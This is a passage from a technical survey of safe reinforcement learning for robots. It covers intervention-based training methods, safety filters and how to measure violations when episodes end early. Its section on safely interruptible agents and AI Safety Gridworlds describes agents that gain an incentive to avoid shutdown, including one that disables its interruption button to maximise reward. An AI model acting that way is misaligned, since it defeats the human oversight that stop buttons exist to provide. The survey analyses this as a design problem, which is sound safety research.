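RIFT also tolerated missed stops. When the expert missed 99% of the steps where it should have stopped the lander, RIFT still landed in 95% of tests, compared with 20% for a method that only learns to avoid stops. False stops do more harm because they cut off the rest of the episode, while missed stops only lower the average penalty. If a landing takes 300 steps, a 1% chance of a false stop at each step interrupts about 95% of good landings. At that rate, RIFT's success fell to 85%. When false stops interrupted 99% of good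 landings, it fell to 61%, about the same as the other method's.

RIFT needs a starting policy that contains useful information about the task. One starting policy, trained only to avoid stops, landed in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT barely changed that success rate. Programs issued all the stops, so the method still needs testing with people, whose mistakes may be less regular than random noise or a fixed delay.

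### Learning as though nobody will intervene

RIFT treats each stop as evidence of a mistake. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, instead aimed to keep interruptions from changing what an agent learns. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Counting only these rewards, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though the designer wanted it to carry boxes.

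Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, such as standing still, without ending the episode. Q-learning meets the definition because its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever action the interruption imposes. If the best next action is worth 10 and standing still is worth 0, Q-learning's target uses 10, while SARSA's uses 0 whenever the interruption makes the robot stand still. SARSA can meet the definition if its target instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

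The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. This rules out a robot that can break. To keep exploring, the agent must also sometimes ignore the interruption signal, with a probability that shrinks to zero over time. An emergency stop on a physical robot does not fit this condition because it should work every time from the start.

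*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows why the termination flag matters here. If a shutdown gives a return of zero, an agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown when it expects positive future reward and to cause it when it expects negative future reward. One of the paper's test environments has a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, and a button that disables the interruption. The agent earns the most reward by pressing the button.

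Recording a stop as a truncation, with no penalty, makes the one-step target the same as if the robot had continued, which removes this incentive from the target. Adding a penalty restores a reason to avoid stops. This helps when the robot's mistakes cause the stops, but it is harmful in the warehouse, where rain causes them. A designer who penalises stops should also make sure the robot can't disable the button or avoid its supervisor.

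### A learned estimate of risk

A program can intervene more often than a person and can check every action before the robot takes it. *Recovery RL* trains a second critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The task policy, which learns only from the task reward, proposes an action. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce the risk, chooses the action instead. The episode then continues, ending early only if a violation still occurs or the robot completes the task.

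Each step goes into two buffers. The recovery policy and the risk critic learn from the first, which records the action the robot took. The task policy learns from the second, which records the action it proposed, along with the reward and next state that followed. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot left, the second buffer records "drive forward" as leading to a left turn. The task policy can then learn that proposing to drive into the wall doesn't help it reach the goal. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed a task in which it had to pull out one block without toppling others.

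The relabelled data describe an environment in which the recovery policy is always active. They don't show what would happen if the robot drove into the wall, so the designer should keep the recovery policy running after training.

*Recovery RL* prepared its risk critic for the block task with 20,000 previously recorded steps, some of them violations, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, but each method had only three training runs. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so a better recovery policy or an earlier trigger might have prevented more of them.

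Wagener and colleagues instead compare the proposed action with what a recovery controller $\mu$ would do. If $\bar Q$ estimates the probability of a later violation under that controller, it takes over when

$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

Suppose a robot is on an icy slope, where it has a 30% chance of falling under the recovery controller and a 32% chance if it takes the policy's proposed action. A fixed risk threshold of 20% would trigger an intervention that barely helps, while a threshold of 5 percentage points on the difference between the two risks would let the policy act. On flat ground, where the risks are 0% and 10%, only the difference threshold would trigger an intervention.

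The learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, even though the real robot continues under the recovery controller. The policy learns to avoid actions that trigger interventions, so the designer can remove the recovery controller after training. This is useful when the controller relies on equipment or computing power available only during training.

Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the trained policy running alone. Let $P$ be the probability that the best safe policy would trigger an intervention, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far the learner falls short of the best return in its altered problem:

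$$\text{lost return}\le\frac{2P}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon,\qquad \text{failure probability}\le\text{that of }\mu+\varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that failure is permanent and that no reward follows it. It also requires a suitable intervention rule, and the second bound is useful only if the recovery controller is safe from the starting state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If $P$ is 1%, the policy loses at most 2 plus $\varepsilon$, but if $P$ is 50%, the bound doesn't rule out losing the full 100.

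The safety guarantee is harder to use because $\varepsilon$ is measured in units of return. To add no more than 1% to the failure probability, the learner must come within 0.01 of the best return, when returns can be as high as 100. Ordinary deep learning algorithms don't guarantee this. In simulated robot tasks, however, the method had only a small fraction as many unsafe training runs as the methods it was compared with.

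### A fixed safe region

*SafeExplorer* decides when to intervene using a designer-chosen measure of how far the robot's height and tilt are from normal standing, rather than a learned estimate. When this distance exceeds a limit, a recovery controller takes over until the robot is back within it. The limit starts tight and loosens during training. The episode continues after an intervention but ends if the robot falls.

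Keeping the recovery steps in the data creates a problem for PPO, which assumes that every action came from the current policy. If the recovery controller takes an action that the policy would almost never choose, PPO treats it as the policy's own and updates the policy incorrectly. The usual correction weights each action by the policy's probability density for it divided by the recovery controller's. This doesn't work if the controller always takes the same action in a given state, because it then has no probability density to divide by.

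*SafeExplorer* masks the recovery steps instead. If $\mathcal R$ is the safe region and $G$ is the total discounted reward of the run, the gradient is

$$\nabla J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbf 1\{s_t\in\mathcal R\}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,G\Big]$$

Only actions inside the region contribute to the sum, because changing the policy's parameters doesn't change what the recovery controller does. The reward after a recovery still counts in $G$, so the policy learns which of its actions led to an intervention. (The method of Wagener and colleagues avoids the problem differently, by ending the learner's episode at the intervention, but it loses the data that follow.)

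The robot earns no task reward during a recovery. If it takes $k$ steps to return to a state worth $V$, the state that triggered the recovery is worth $\gamma^kV$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $V = 100$, that value is about 90 for a 10-step recovery and 61 for a 50-step one. This discourages the policy from triggering interventions, especially long ones. The formula is exact only if the robot and the recovery controller are both deterministic.

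Another training term makes the policy imitate the recovery controller's actions, but only those from successful recoveries. The experiments used three simulated robots, with ten training runs per method on each.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the recovery controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
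| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The reductions of 255, 43 and 21 times apply only if a recovery controller already exists. The researchers trained theirs in simulation and ran no experiments on a physical robot. The last column includes the falls from training the controller, as if it were used for only one task. Reusing it for several tasks would give a larger reduction per task.

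SafeExplorer's reward matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, methods that constrain the expected number of falls led to about as few falls as SafeExplorer. With one of these methods, constrained policy optimization, Ant fell 838 times, about as often as with SafeExplorer, but earned less than half the reward. Go1 fell 37,364 times with the same method, more than twice as often as with PPO.

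These results depend on more than masking. On HalfCheetah, a version with masking but without the value formula or the imitation term earned the lowest reward of any version tested. On Ant, where the recovery controller failed more often, imitating successful recoveries made the largest difference. No version without the imitation term reached the target reward there in more than two of ten runs.

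The gradient is unbiased for the policy and recovery controller working together, not for the policy alone. On Go1, the recovery controller was still active on about 5% of steps at the end of training, so the designer should leave it in place. A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. On another simulated robot, weak controllers led to about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO. The researchers recommend testing how often the controller succeeds before using it to train a policy.

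### Training without violations

These methods reduce violations during training, but some research aims to prevent them altogether. Shi and colleagues showed that preventing every violation requires prior knowledge, so each guarantee depends on what the designer knows before training starts.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, use a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Their method, S-3PO, has a dynamics model $f$ that predicts the next state and a safety index $\phi$ that rises with danger. The filter chooses the action $a^*$ nearest to the proposed action $a$ that satisfies

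$$\phi(f(s,a^*))\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}$$

If the robot is inside the safe set, it has to stay there, and if it is outside, the index has to fall by at least $\eta$ or reach zero. (The printed formula tests $a$ instead of $a^*$, which would leave the replacement action unchecked.)

As with the rejected actions in Leave No Trace, the policy never experiences the result of its unsafe proposals. S-3PO therefore calculates an "imaginary cost" for the action not taken:

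$$\Delta\phi=\phi(f(s,a))-\phi(f(s,a^*))$$

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and, for simplicity, the index is the shortfall in distance. The proposed action would take the robot to 0.3 metres, giving an index of 0.2. The filter keeps it at 0.5 metres, giving an index of 0. The imaginary cost is 0.2, although the robot never came too close. Penalising the size of the correction would be less informative, because a tiny change in steering can prevent a serious collision.

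The episode continues after each correction, and the learner tries to reduce the largest imaginary cost in an episode to zero. If the robot starts in a safe state, a policy has zero imaginary cost with the filter exactly when it would commit no violation without it. A policy that reaches zero can therefore run without the filter after training.

The guarantee of no violations during training covers a mobile robot avoiding obstacles on a flat surface. It assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the model matches them exactly. The robot must be able to produce any acceleration and turning rate within known limits. The time between control steps must approach zero, and only one obstacle can be dangerous at a time. In a crowded room, several obstacles could be dangerous at once, and the model could be wrong if a wheel slips. A designer with such an accurate model could also train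 in simulation, where violations do no harm.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) allows for errors in the model. Its method learns the dynamics from data and draws many possible versions consistent with that data. Before each episode, it looks for a policy that keeps the expected cost below the budget in every version, with a safety margin. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough that new data would be useful. Exploration ends when no safe policy does this.

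With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the designer knows a limit on the error of the initial model. It also requires at least one starting policy that is safe under every initially plausible version of the dynamics. The method must also sample enough of these versions that one is close to the true dynamics.

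If the closest version has an error of at most $\zeta$, the margin is

$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d}\;\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step and $\sigma$ is the size of the random disturbances. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and disturbances of 0.1, an error of only 0.0001 requires a margin of 20. Doubling the episode length raises the margin to 80. The theory can also require a very large number of sampled models, though Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

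Because the guarantee covers only expected cost, an individual run can still contain a serious violation.

In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it. Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, starting from a policy learned from earlier real-world driving. Over three training runs, the car improved its reward and stayed within the limit on collision energy. This result is encouraging, but the proof does not cover the car's dynamics model, which was a group of neural networks. The proof covers only models based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction.

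## Measuring safety when episodes end early

Suppose robot A typically falls on step 50, which ends its episode, while robot B typically completes a 1,000-step episode with five violations. Each violation has a cost of 1.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 1 | 5 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 20 | 5 |

Cost per episode measures the harm in one run, so it is the right figure if the robot is deployed once and nobody restarts it after a fall. Violations per 1,000 steps measures the harm in a given amount of operation. Robot A falls in each of the 20 episodes it needs to walk 1,000 steps. Neither figure reflects severity. If robot B's violations are brief torque spikes, five of them may do less damage than one fall, so falls and torque violations need separate counts.

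Dividing the number of violations by the number of steps corrects for the length of an episode but not for what would have happened after it ended. If a policy has an independent 0.5% chance of a violation on each step, it averages 5 violations in a 1,000-step episode. Ending the episode at the first violation lowers the average to 0.99 violations and 199 steps, so the rate is still 5 per 1,000 steps.

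The rate does change if one violation leads to others. Suppose robot A stays on the ground after its fall and receives a cost of 1 on every step there. If the episode continues, 951 of every 1,000 steps are unsafe, which reflects the time spent on the ground. If the episode ends at the fall, 20 of every 1,000 steps are unsafe, one for each fall.

The violation rate also depends on how the designer averages it. Suppose one episode has one violation, on its 50th and last step, and another runs for 1,000 steps without any. Dividing total violations by total steps gives 1 in 1,050, or 0.95 per 1,000 steps. Averaging the two episodes' separate rates, 20 and 0 per 1,000 steps, gives 10. The first method is the right one for measuring harm per hour of operation.

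### Training and the finished policy

Harm during training and harm by the finished policy need separate counts because either can be low while the other is high. For example, Turchetta and colleagues' teacher prevented nearly all failures during training but did not produce a safer lander. Training counts also include harm from the random actions the learner takes to explore, which designers often turn off once the policy is in use.

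Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym and recommended separate figures for the finished policy and for training. They report the average reward and cost per episode for the finished policy, and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps, for training.

Averaged over 18 tasks, the final policies from a Lagrangian version of PPO had only 2.6% as much cost above the limit as those from ordinary PPO, but the cost rate over training was 24.5% of ordinary PPO's. The percentages differ partly because the cost rate also includes costs within the limit.

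Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can be low after a long training run even if there were many violations early on. For example, 100,000 violations in the first million steps give a cost rate of 0.1. Another nine million steps without a violation lower the rate to 0.01, but the total is still 100,000. A designer training on hardware therefore also needs to know the total.

The total also depends on whether it counts falls or unsafe steps. Suppose an untrained robot always falls after 100 steps and can't get up. If each fall ends the episode, a million steps of training contain 10,000 falls, each counting as one unsafe step. If every episode runs for 1,000 steps, the same amount of training contains only 1,000 falls, but the robot spends about 900,000 steps on the ground. Ending episodes early therefore produces ten times as many falls but about one-ninetieth as many unsafe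 steps. On a physical robot, the number of falls is probably the better guide to damage.

Training totals should also include the harm from training any supporting controller, such as SafeExplorer's recovery controller.

### Testing under the deployment rule

A test should end when the real run would end. Suppose a walking robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling on each step. At 50 steps a second, it completes about 90% of 20-second training episodes without falling. In an hour-long shift, it takes 180,000 steps and would fall about 18 times, so it has almost no chance of finishing without a fall. Testing it only in 20-second episodes would make it look fairly reliable. Short tests also miss problems that build up slowly, such as an overheating motor.

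The rule for ending episodes can be more lenient in training than in deployment. Wang and colleagues allow two collisions per training episode but end a test at the first one. If they had tested under the training rule, some runs that reached the goal after a collision would have counted as successes.

The rule for ending episodes in training can also be stricter than the one in use. If training episodes end when the robot tilts more than 30 degrees but nothing will stop the real robot there, the test has to continue past 30 degrees. Otherwise a policy that lets the robot regain its balance gets the same score as one that lets it fall on someone. If a recovery controller will be active in use, it should be active in the test, and the designer should count how often it takes over.

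### Episode lengths and cost limits in the benchmarks

In the Safety Gym experiments, every episode lasts 1,000 steps and a violation doesn't end it. The environments supply the costs but leave the limit to the designer, and Ray and colleagues chose an average of 25 per episode. They express the condition that the average training episode stays within the limit as

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}}\le d$$

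where $\rho_c$ is the cost rate, $T_{\text{ep}}$ the average episode length and $d$ the limit. With 1,000-step episodes, the cost rate can be at most 0.025. Over the 10 million training steps they used for the simpler robots, that allows 250,000 unsafe steps, which is acceptable only in simulation.

The formula also shows that the limit is hard to interpret without the episode length. If episodes last 50 steps on average, the same limit of 25 allows a cost rate of 0.5, or one violation every two steps.

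*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, and also used a cost limit of 25 in its experiments. It reports cost as a multiple of the limit, so a score of 1.10 means an average cost of 27.5. According to its documentation, episodes are truncated after 1,000 steps in the tasks where a robot drives to a series of goals.

The benchmark's velocity tasks use robots from Gymnasium, and their cost depends only on speed. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) found that early termination made the cost per episode deceptively low on the hopper version. A hopper that breaks the speed limit on every step until it falls and ends the episode on step 20 has a cost of 20, which is within the cost limit, while one that hops for 1,000 steps and speeds on 30 of them exceeds it.

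The same problem affects comparisons between a method that ends episodes when the budget runs out and one that continues. In the OmniSafe benchmark, for example, the early-terminated methods' costs of exactly 25.00 probably show only where the test episodes stopped. On one task with that score, in which a car presses buttons, unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 374. A policy with violations at that rate would use up a budget of 25 in about 67 steps. Another policy might last 900 steps and get the same score, and the benchmark table doesn't include the episode lengths needed to tell them apart. Reward is also hard to compare, because a shorter episode leaves less time to earn it.

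The results for the humanoid velocity task are more convincing. Early-terminated PPO had a cost of 0.00 and earned a reward of 6,321, compared with 6,465 for constrained policy optimization. A policy that fell early could hardly have earned that much.

For a fair comparison, the designer should test all the finished policies under the same rule for ending episodes, whatever rule each had in training. If the real robot will keep going after a violation, every test should run for the full 1,000 steps. If the robot will stop, each test should end at the first violation, and the results should include the number of steps completed.

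### How long violations last

Two policies can have the same cost even if one has brief, scattered violations and the other has a single long one. Eckel and colleagues distinguish them by the maximum number of consecutive cost steps, or MCC, relative to the length of the episode:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{\text{longest unbroken run of steps with a cost}}{\text{number of steps in the episode}}$$

Ten isolated violations in 1,000 steps give an MCC of 0.001, while ten in a row give 0.01. EMCC is the expected MCC over episodes.

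If every episode ends at the first violation, the longest run of violations is always one step. The MCC then depends only on when the violation happened and cannot show how long it would have lasted. Robot A's MCC is 1/50, or 0.02.

Averaging can also hide a rare, long violation. Suppose one policy overloads a joint for 25 consecutive steps in every 1,000-step episode, and another does so for 500 consecutive steps in 5% of episodes. Both have an EMCC of 0.025. The designer should therefore also report the longest violation in any test episode, which is 25 steps for the first policy and 500 for the second.

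*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures how often training violates the cost limit and how long it takes to recover. It divides training into epochs of 20,000 steps and counts an epoch as unsafe if its average cost per episode is over the limit. Violation frequency is the share of epochs that are unsafe. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.

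Suppose the cost limit is 25 and five consecutive epochs have average costs of 22, 31, 28, 24 and 20. Two of the five exceed the limit, so the violation frequency is 40%. The violation starts in the second epoch and ends in the fourth, so the time to safety is two epochs, or 40,000 steps. For a robot that makes 50 decisions a second, that is about 13 minutes. Time to safety measures how quickly the learner corrects its policy, not how quickly a robot escapes danger, which may happen much sooner or not at all.

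Both measures use averages, so with a limit of 25, an epoch with 19 episodes at a cost of 0 and one at a cost of 480 counts as safe because its average is 24. Early termination distorts both measures further. If each episode ends at the first violation, its cost is at most 1, so every epoch counts as safe even if the robot falls in every episode.

Belouadah and colleagues also measure violation frequency only after the first 30% of training, which leaves out 3 million of their 10 million steps. This is reasonable for studying how steady a method becomes, but the early steps may well contain the most violations, so on a physical robot the count has to start from the first step.

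### How much a clean test record proves

If each run has an independent probability $p$ of failure, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=300$, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

A robot that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 1%. For $n$ such runs, the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

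| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Total time at 20 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 33 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 100 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 hours |

A bound of 1% per run can be weak if the runs are short. The 300 runs in the table total 100 minutes of walking. If the chance of a fall is constant over time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 falls per hour. A single failure in those runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6% per run.

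Published tests are often much smaller. Eckel and colleagues tested their final policies on 10 or 100 episodes, and Ji and colleagues used 10 evaluation iterations over three random seeds. Tests this small can give a reasonable average when most episodes have some cost, but they can miss rare, severe violations. If a policy has 500 overloads in each of 5% of its episodes and none in the rest, there is a 60% chance that ten test episodes will include no overloads. If one of the ten has them, the measured average is 50 per episode, twice the true value.

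The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Three hundred runs on the same dry staircase provide little evidence about a wet one. The results also don't apply to a retrained policy, because retraining with a different random seed produces a different policy with its own failure probability.

### What to report

A report on a system whose episodes can end early should give:

- the rule that ended each episode, in training and in testing, and whether a recovery controller was active
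- the average episode length, and the share of episodes that ended in failure, in success or at the time limit
- violations per episode and per 1,000 steps, with a separate count for each type of violation
- the longest and the largest violation in any test
- total violations and total steps in training, including those for any supporting controller
- the number of trained policies, the number of test runs for each, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability
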